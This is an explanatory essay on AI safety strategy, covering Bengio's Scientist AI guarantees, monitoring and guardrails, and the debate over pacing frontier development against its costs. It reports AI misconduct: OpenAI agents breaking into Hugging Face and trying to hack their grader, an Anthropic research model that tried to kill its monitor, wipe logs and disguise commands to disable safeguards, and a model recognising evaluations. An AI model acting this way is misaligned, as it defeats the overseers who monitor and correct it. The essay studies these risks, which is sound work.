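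$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

- $\nu_t(\text{dangerous})$ is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous at step $t$.
- $R_{\text{shell}}$ measures how rare dangerous Predictors are before training. Sort all the possible random starting networks into bands by their loss, which is how far they are from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band.
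- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

If one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the risk is at most one in a billion. If training could make them up to a trillion times more common, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that both factors are small is hard, and the paper concedes that nobody can compute either directly.

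For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number is so tiny because the example does. If a network had learned that a warm tone means a safe conversation, this one mistake could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share might be nearer to 1% than to $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to clash with other things the Predictor has learned, so that training would penalise it. That seems reasonable for a glaring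 misunderstanding but less so for a subtle one.

The rarity of dangerous Predictors also offers no protection if training selects for them. In his 2025 talk, Bengio estimated that choosing moves at random in Go would produce a winning strategy with a probability of about $10^{-200}$. Programs still learn to win at Go because their training rewards winning. The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ therefore depends on consequence invariance. If training never rewards harmful results, dangerous Predictors could become common only through an accidental link between danger and a good training score.

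The whole safety case rests on these assumptions:

- Training aims at the posterior and gets no signal from the consequences of answers.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band.
- Training doesn't favour them by accident.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting probabilities in order to steer the result.
- The posterior itself is safe enough behind the guardrail.

The last assumption fails if the data give no warning of a hazard. It can also fail because small risks add up. Ten actions that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5 would each stay below a threshold of 1. But if the increases add, the odds of harm become about 148 times as high, which raises a 0.1% chance to about 13%. The authors say that a real system would need a budget for the total risk, and they leave the details to future work.

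The paper also has a simpler result for readers who doubt that training avoids dangerous Predictors. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes as safe as the posterior. This gives little assurance about a system with limited computing power.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for the public, concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, because a deceptive Predictor would have to give false probabilities, which training penalises. This is an attraction of the design, but it addresses only the danger of a Predictor with hidden aims. More accurate answers would also help someone planning an attack.

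The paper explicitly excludes deliberate misuse, attacks that trick the system with hostile inputs, groups of Predictors that interact, and agents built on top of a Predictor. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it internally represents as true, because a network might encode beliefs that it cannot express as statements. The exclusion of misuse matters because anyone who wanted to could remove the guardrail. Bengio himself told 80,000 Hours that he now considers a small group using AI to seize power more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the accident.

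### What LawZero has tested and what it has promised

The theory is far ahead of the experiments. The July 2026 paper reports no trained Scientist AI. It sets out requirements for the software that sorts claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm. It does propose testing its claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by training many Predictors, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. The test could refute the claim by finding many, but finding none would not prove it.

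Bengio described two kinds of experiment in April. In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune an existing model, or train it further, on the new objective. He hopes deception will fall as fine-tuning continues, without a loss of ability. But his team found early on that most of the openly available models it tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything at all, so a drop in scores will not by itself show that honesty training has made a model less able. He suspects that the models' developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks.

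Funding is less of an obstacle than it was. LawZero started in June 2025 with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by that August, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments promised it C$300 million for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). LawZero (2026) announced the sum as "up to" 300 million, so the final amount may be lower.

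Bengio admits that the first working versions probably won't meet the conditions for the theorem's guarantees. The guarantees hold only for a model trained from scratch, not for an existing model that has been fine-tuned, which is much cheaper. He thinks a fine-tuned system would probably be fine anyway, and that the theory is still useful for deciding which shortcuts to avoid. But a fine-tuned model starts with whatever it absorbed from imitating people, which is what he wants to avoid. Its safety would have to rest on test results, as the safety of today's models does.

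### Turning a predictor into an agent

Most customers want AI that does things, so Bengio proposes asking the Predictor how likely a step is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. Code can then choose a step that is likely to succeed and unlikely to cause harm.

An agent that searches for high-scoring actions will also tend to find harmful ones that the guardrail wrongly passes. If the guardrail passes one harmful action in 1,000, it will almost certainly stop an agent that proposes only one, but an agent that searches through 10,000 harmful variations will find about ten that get through. Bengio concedes that the situation is "hopeless" against a fully adversarial agent. He would therefore use one network as both agent and guardrail, and train it so that the agent doesn't exploit areas where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. He believes the same mathematics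 will cover this combined system, but the July paper doesn't include it, and in April he said this version might take years rather than months.

Until then, LawZero wants to put its guardrail around other companies' agents. It doesn't control how those companies train their agents, so it can't use Bengio's solution. An agent that never sees the guardrail's decisions would have more trouble finding the guardrail's mistakes, and the guardrail would at least be independent. Wiblin mentioned that Anthropic was using its model Mythos to monitor Mythos. A company that doesn't trust a model has little reason to trust it to guard itself, and a less intelligent guard with a different design might catch things that Mythos would let pass.

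People also object that a system which only predicts will fall behind one that learns by acting. Bengio replies that the Predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next, and can estimate which experiment would be most informative. He expects it to be more capable than current models, because it has to reason in explicit steps and look for causes. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio said companies were too focused on the next small improvement, but acknowledged that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. They have had the paper since July, which is too short a time to tell who was right.

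### Cost and timing

Critics also argue, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio expects training it to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size, because most of the methods are the same. A company that used a full-sized Scientist AI to monitor its existing model would need roughly twice the computing power. A guardrail could be smaller, since it only has to predict harm, but a competitive agent would need a frontier-sized model and billions of dollars. LawZero can't pay for that even with the new government money, so it plans to use results from small models to persuade companies or governments to pay for a large one.

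Wiblin argued for spending the effort on existing models instead. If fixing their worst faults would cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, and a much better design could remove the last 10%, the fixes would be worth four times as much as the new design. Bengio replied that the two don't exclude each other, that even a 1% risk of catastrophe is unacceptable to him, and that his programme would cost a fraction of what the companies already spend. His reply is a good argument for paying for the small experiments now, but the case for spending billions depends on their results.

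## The case for more safety research and slower capability growth

Many people inside the AI companies want something close to what Wiblin suggested to Bengio, which was to spend the effort on existing models. They would keep language models, do more to make them safe, and let capability grow more slowly while the safety work catches up. The extra safety work has wide support, but the slowdown is more divisive. Even people who favour one disagree about how much of a slowdown is enough and whether the companies asking for it are sincere.

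### Four areas of safety research

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a two-day meeting in May. Its steering committee included Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from China, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea also contributed.

Bengio and colleagues sort the research they want into four areas, which work as layers of defence. For a model that is good at breaking into computers, risk assessment measures how good it is and how much it would help an attacker. Development research covers ways to build the model so that it won't help attackers, and ways to verify this. Control means monitoring the model in use and stepping in when something goes wrong. Societal resilience means preparing the world outside the model, for example by patching vulnerable software faster.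 Resilience became a separate area only in 2026, after a year in which misuse and malfunctions kept getting past the other layers.

Bengio and colleagues find that investment in capability continues to outpace safety efforts. Revenue from frontier models has grown by more than 400% in a year, and AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the GDP of one of the world's thirty largest economies. Neither figure measures how much funding safety research receives.

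The document also argues that safety research helps AI spread. A firm won't let an agent pay its invoices if the agent sometimes pays the wrong supplier, so research that prevents this error makes the agent easier to sell. Bengio and colleagues add that a few notorious accidents can turn people against a technology everywhere. This gives competitors a reason to share safety findings, as Boeing and Airbus do.

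Companies have the strongest commercial incentive to fund safety research on problems that customers notice. If unreliable agents lose sales, companies already have a good reason to pay for reliability research. But if somebody started a pandemic with a model's help, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer, so the risk of losing sales is a weak incentive to prevent it. More research alone won't be enough. According to Bengio and colleagues, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and developers need stronger incentives to use them.

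### When capability outruns safety

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, offers a simple model of why speed matters. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows how close the frontier is to the edge, and capability restraint holds the frontier back when it gets too close.

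Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak flashlight for finding it. They also need to be able to stand still until they have melted the slime in front of them.

Some invented numbers show how the pieces interact. Suppose the edge of the safety range starts $m = 6$ units ahead of the frontier. Each month the frontier advances by $c$ units and the edge by $s$ units. If $c$ is larger than $s$, the frontier reaches the edge after

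$$t = \frac{m}{c - s}$$

months.

| Capability growth per month ($c$) | Safety progress per month ($s$) | Frontier reaches the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | After 3 months |
| 3 | 2 | After 6 months |
| 1.5 | 1 | After 12 months |
| 1.5 | 2 | Never |

In this example, doubling safety progress keeps the frontier inside the range for three more months and halving capability growth keeps it there for nine more, but only doing both keeps it there permanently.

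When the frontier passes the edge, the developer has a system that it can't run safely. It may not know this, because nothing dramatic has to happen. The longer it takes to notice, the longer it has to pause. With $c = 3$ and $s = 1$, a developer that notices after four months is two units past the edge and has to pause for two months. One that notices after a year is 18 units past it and has to pause for 18 months.

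A lot therefore depends on risk evaluation, which is unreliable. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. According to Bengio and colleagues, Apollo concluded that its evaluations couldn't reliably show whether the model was aligned.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the model leaves out a great deal. Capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of degree, and developers affect one another, so one careful company does not protect against a careless one. Someone who thinks AI is safe by default might not draw an edge. The example's assumption that the two rates vary independently is also doubtful, because safety researchers may need more capable models to make progress.

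In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks some opponents of restraint avoid its basic logic. If they admit that humanity might survive only by slowing down, and still refuse to slow down, then in his view they are planning to die in those cases. He most wants societies to have the option of slowing down, which he calls "building the brakes". He also disagrees with people who would give up on technical safety research and campaign only for restraint. In his model, a halt without safety research would not raise the level of capability that can be developed safely.

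Carlsmith acknowledges that restraint could backfire. Enforcing it internationally could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and a badly designed attempt could provoke a backlash. Progress could also build up during the restraint and then reach a society that had not adapted to it.

### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks for the means to slow down later rather than immediately, although MediaPost described it as a call for a slowdown.

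Supporters of slower capability growth have argued that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and several founders of Anthropic. They help set the pace that worries them, and signing did not commit their companies to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The signatories were self-selected, so the statement can't show what most employees think, but it does show that the worry is common among senior people with early knowledge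 of what the models can do.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that progress would still seem fast. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in a reply that "we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

Amodei wants developers to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he doesn't want to halt training. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing a speed, going faster when security and resilience are good and slower when institutions can't keep up. A pause, he argues, risks halting progress and then resuming it from a worse position.

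Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

Two developments persuaded Amodei to ask for a slower pace. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The other development was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months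 a similar swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

An Anthropic experiment shows what researchers can learn from current models. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that were vulnerable to cheating. They gave it a hard proof to write in Lean while a monitor watched for a particular cheat. When the model couldn't find an honest solution, it tried to kill the monitor and wipe the log. When a second safeguard blocked those commands, it disguised them and tried to switch off other protections. It tried to get round the safeguard in 38% of sessions with one prompt and 86% with a more aggressive one, compared with 0% and 2% for the version from before this training. If Amodei is right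 about the models of 2023, researchers could not have run this experiment on them.

Amodei's argument about 2023 is still weaker than it sounds. That year's open letter called for time for governments to act as well as for laboratory research, and he now lists public deliberation among the benefits of a slower pace. Legislators could have begun that work once GPT-4 was released. The letter also called on developers to make existing systems more accurate, and those systems already produced plenty of hallucinations to study.

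The bacteria comparison could also justify waiting forever, because next year's models may make today's look primitive. Amodei can avoid this conclusion only if today's models are similar enough to dangerous ones for researchers to learn from them, and still weak enough to study safely. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both conditions, since the agents organised an attack and did little harm. But the attack began in an evaluation, which casts some doubt on whether researchers can study such models safely.

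### How the time would be used

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. According to Ball, he names four areas that would benefit:

- operational excellence, which includes monitoring, sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment) and finding faults in training data and environments
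- alignment
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- testing and evaluation, which needs more varied tests because capable models get better at hiding problems.

Operational excellence would probably improve safety fastest, since existing methods could have prevented so many recent incidents. A company can fix a leaky test environment without a scientific breakthrough, but it may need to take engineers off the next release, which risks falling behind competitors. Nobody can say how much a year of work on alignment and interpretability would achieve.

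Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is not convinced that the proposed measures address the risk Amodei describes. This doubt is reasonable, because better containment might have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment, while slower progress would not have. But a slowdown would give companies more time to fix their containment before a much stronger group of agents got out.

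Ball complains that all four areas produce knowledge that stays inside the company. Her main example partly undercuts this, because Anthropic published the experiment on its research blog. She makes a better case that the knowledge didn't reach users. Two weeks later, the security page for Claude Code, the coding tool in which the researchers ran the model, still warned about outside attackers but didn't mention that a model might work around the safeguards itself. Ball accepts that the cheating model was made for research and that the experiment doesn't show the commercial version behaving this way.

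A slower schedule doesn't by itself make a company spend the extra time on safety or share what it learns. To address this, Amodei proposes combining the slower schedule with outside evaluators who work inside the companies and can publish what they find.

### Critics who think pacing is too weak

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits. One proposal is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily.

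In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from wide distributions, and the project's model may be wrong. Still, Amodei asks for a year or two, and his most specific proposal seems to gain only a few months. He can fairly answer that a government agency could lengthen the wait and that the wait is only one of his measures.

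Lifland and his colleagues welcome the waiting period but think the risk will become very small only after many years of slowdown. They don't believe people are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the research. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If the negotiations failed, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

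The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he said Dario Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h when he needed to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 after reading that the wait would be 14 days per generation of Claude. Even over six more generations, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total only 84 days.

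The comparison leaves out Amodei's reasons for continuing to develop AI. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI could cure most major diseases and because authoritarian states might build it first. But the fog fairly describes the state of risk evaluation. A driver who can't see the edge can't know that 50 km/h is slow enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that he asserts this more than he argues for it. How much slowing is enough depends on how quickly alignment research can advance, and neither Amodei nor his critics have a good measure of that.

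### Can a company that keeps building ask for a slowdown?

People can consistently support a rule for everyone without following it alone, just as they can favour higher taxes without donating to the treasury. Anthropic made this kind of argument in a passage that Downes quotes, saying that a pause by one lab would change which lab was ahead without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

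The argument is less convincing for a company in the lead. Such a company could do what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", which means slowing down and spending the extra time on safety without falling behind. This option lasts only as long as the lead, and it can make matters worse if everybody races to get one. Karpf (2026) says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning. If so, Anthropic could use this option.

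Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and substantial parts of its lead many times, but its newest commitments look modest. Besides the 14-day wait, the company is delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while its other research continues. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei defends staying ahead with his "Race to the Top" argument. When a recruit chooses Anthropic over a rival because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the rival why. After a few such conversations, he says, rivals almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can improve others' practices from behind, though its influence is weaker. Drawing on both admissions, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race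 towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right about the practices, the extra influence from leading is probably not worth the acceleration.

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but puts commerce first. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a possible market of $30 trillion, and Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, for instance by making rivals adopt tests it already runs. He expects evaluators with desks at the company to end up either working for the industry or outmatched by it, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He says supervisors can do their job inside banks because the government requires them to be there.

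Some of the proposals may not favour Anthropic. Compulsory testing would be easier for a large company that already does it, but a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would set the leader back most and help its followers catch up. The November essay also meets Karpf's objection about banks, at least in principle. Amodei now wants the law to require the evaluators and to let the government block dangerous models, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical, strongly agrees with him about liability. Karpf's remaining objection is that an AI company is helping to write the rules for AI companies. He would rather have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce the rules more aggressively and hold the industry liable for the harm its products cause.

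## The case for putting capability first

Amodei, Lifland and Häggström all think AI is advancing too fast, and they argue about how much to slow it down. Many investors, executives and officials think the greater danger is going too slowly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". More moderate supporters argue that delay means more deaths and less wealth, that customers already pay for reliability, that engineers learn safety by building, and that officials are bad at choosing between technologies.

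### Delay costs lives and wealth

AI already brings measurable medical benefits. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each image for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms.

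A harder test is how many cancers are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of about one woman in 4,800. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore supports only the claim that AI screening is not much worse on this measure. It did not report whether fewer women died. Radiologists are scarce, though, so doing at least as well with less of their time is already a benefit.

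Microsoft's MAI-DxO attempts a much broader job. It simulates a panel of experts to decide what to ask the patient, choose tests, and revise hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Park's Korean article *Better than a doctor* (2026) reported that general physicians got 36% right with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

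The physicians worked alone, but hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not test. The cases were also simulated, so the study did not establish whether patients would do better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center have tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases, among other things, and found that it matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

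If results like these spread through medicine, slowing AI down could cost a great many lives. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is only an assumption, and that a slowdown would postpone this benefit by a year. The delay would cost 6 million lives. If it also made a disaster that kills everybody less likely, it would save, on average, 8.2 billion lives times the reduction in risk. The two sides balance when the reduction is

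$$\frac{6 \text{ million}}{8.2 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.07\%$$

or 0.07 percentage points. Other assumptions move the answer a long way:

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent 1% of deaths | 0.007 points |
| AI would prevent 10% of deaths | 0.07 points |
| AI would prevent 50% of deaths | 0.37 points |
| AI would prevent 10% of deaths, and what counts is years of life: 10 for each death prevented, 40 for each person a disaster kills | 0.02 points |
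| AI would prevent 10% of deaths, and 82 billion future people count as well | 0.007 points |

The delay is worth accepting on every row for someone who expects a year of safety work to cut the risk by one percentage point. But someone who puts the whole risk at 0.05% should reject the delay on the second and third rows, because safety work could cut the risk by at most 0.05 percentage points.

Similar arithmetic applies to wealth. If AI would raise a country's income by 10%, a year's delay costs a tenth of a year's income. Americans already feel some of the gain. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that investment in data centres has sped up the economy and lifted share prices. But that growth comes from building AI and doesn't show that the finished systems will earn the money back.

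### Bostrom's argument about timing

Nick Bostrom, who proposed differential technological development in 2002, has since worked out the case against long delays in some detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as people often do. Some 170,000 people die every day, and everybody now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

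His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability $x$, everybody dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

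$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. Neither number is a recommendation, since people can also wait for the risk to fall.

Bostrom's next model therefore asks how long to wait. Let $p_0$ be the risk of disaster today and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let $m_0$ be the annual death rate before superintelligence and $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch. The wait that gives people the most years of life is

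$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}$$

or no wait at all if this is negative. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these results:

| Annual fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
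| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months |

The formula favours a long wait only when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is hopelessly slow, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The result is still startling when risk falls by 10% a year, because the formula then favours a launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone.

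One simplification makes short delays look more harmful than they are. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, whatever their age. The real figure is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are not old. If risk falls by 10% a year, some delay is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 6% using the real death rate, compared with 19% using Bostrom's.

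In Bostrom's analysis, the best wait before building superintelligence gets longer if people care less about the distant future, or value each extra year less when they already have many. It gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Old and sick people lose the most by waiting, so giving priority to the worst off also favours speed.

His most useful refinement separates the time before developers have such a system from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after they build it, when researchers can study the actual system and use its abilities to help them. He therefore recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for perhaps months or a few years before full deployment. His case for speed thus also supports making sure developers are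 able to stop. He also considers letting test results decide the length of the pause, so that developers would launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures.

### How strong is the case against delay?

The calculations count only people alive today. Bostrom said in an online discussion that he would not endorse this stance all things considered, but thought it worth working out as one part of a fuller view. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the danger from AI against other threats to humanity, and was still surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational to take. In the same model, selfish people have more reason to gamble, because they will die within decades anyway, while humanity might last far longer. A company head who wants to live to see superintelligence might therefore accept a risk that is much too high for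 everyone else's descendants.

Rushing to develop advanced AI also makes sense only if the AI is safe to keep before launch. Bostrom's formulas assume that all the danger comes at launch, although he notes that a real launch would probably be gradual. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a dangerous model could likewise do harm before its developer decided to release it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is old enough to benefit from faster medical progress, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

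Slower frontier development need not delay most medical AI either. The Swedish trial used Transpara 1.7.0, a specialised mammography product (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). It enrolled its last participants in December 2022, so a pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would not have affected it. Microsoft's system is better evidence for moving quickly, because it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of its improvement came from stronger underlying models (Syzov, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI outdoes doctors in difficult cases*, in Ukrainian). But Microsoft is only now starting to study it with hospital patients. Bostrom himself points out that new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to spread, so hospitals could spend years putting existing models to use.

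Going fast can also cause delay. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) warns that a disaster could bring a furious public backlash and excessive regulation. To take an invented example, if rushing carried a 20% chance of an accident that led to a ten-year ban, the expected delay would be two years, longer than many proposed slowdowns. Anyone who counts the deaths from a slowdown should therefore include those from a ban after an accident.

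### Customers already pay for reliability

Companies may not need a law to make them care about safety, because unreliable agents already lose sales. Andreessen's manifesto relies on this sort of discipline, in which a seller whose customers stay away must improve or leave the market. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in September 2026 over safety concerns, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing "sometimes" meant not training a model at all. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also stress each company's responsibility for its own products.

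A market can match reliability to buyers' different needs better than a regulator can. A hospital, a bank and a games studio need different kinds of reliability, and each can decide how much to pay for it. A single official standard might be too strict for the studio and too lax for the hospital.

The argument fails when the harm falls on someone who is not a customer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sometimes attacks other companies' computers, which costs its users $5 million and strangers $100 million. A fix would cost the developer $20 million and prevent all $105 million of damage. But the users would pay at most $5 million for the fix, so a developer that cares only about sales would not make it. Hugging Face was in the strangers' position in July, since it was not the customer for OpenAI's test.

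Supporters of the market have a good answer in liability. If the strangers can sue for their $100 million, the developer saves money by fixing the fault. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump and others point to civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect safe products. Liability also doesn't require courts to know beforehand which design is safest.

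But a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion in damage, roughly the scale of the internet attack that Amodei fears. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so it has too little reason to spend on prevention. Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap, though insurers would struggle to price an accident that has never happened. Victims would also have to prove which company's agent harmed them, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

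Customers can't always judge what they are buying, either. They can see a new ability in a demonstration, but confirming that a model is reliable takes much longer, and a rare fault may not show up in a trial period. Mills reports that leading models now show less of how they reach their answers, and also describes strong commercial pressure toward greater capability. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and OpenAI and Anthropic need steadily better models to justify the prices at which they hope to sell shares.

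### Engineers learn safety by building and deploying

Some faults are so rare that only wide use will reveal them. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks. It has about a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a single disaster:

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99$$

If an AI system causes a disaster about once in a million tasks, and customers give it 100 million tasks a month, it will cause about 100 disasters a month. No amount of thought beforehand is certain to find such a fault, but engineers who see it happen can study and correct it. Bostrom, like Carlsmith, warns that a pause could end in a sudden jump to systems that society has had no chance to adapt to.

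Aviation shows how this kind of learning works. The British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline stopped flying Comets, made changes and started again in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

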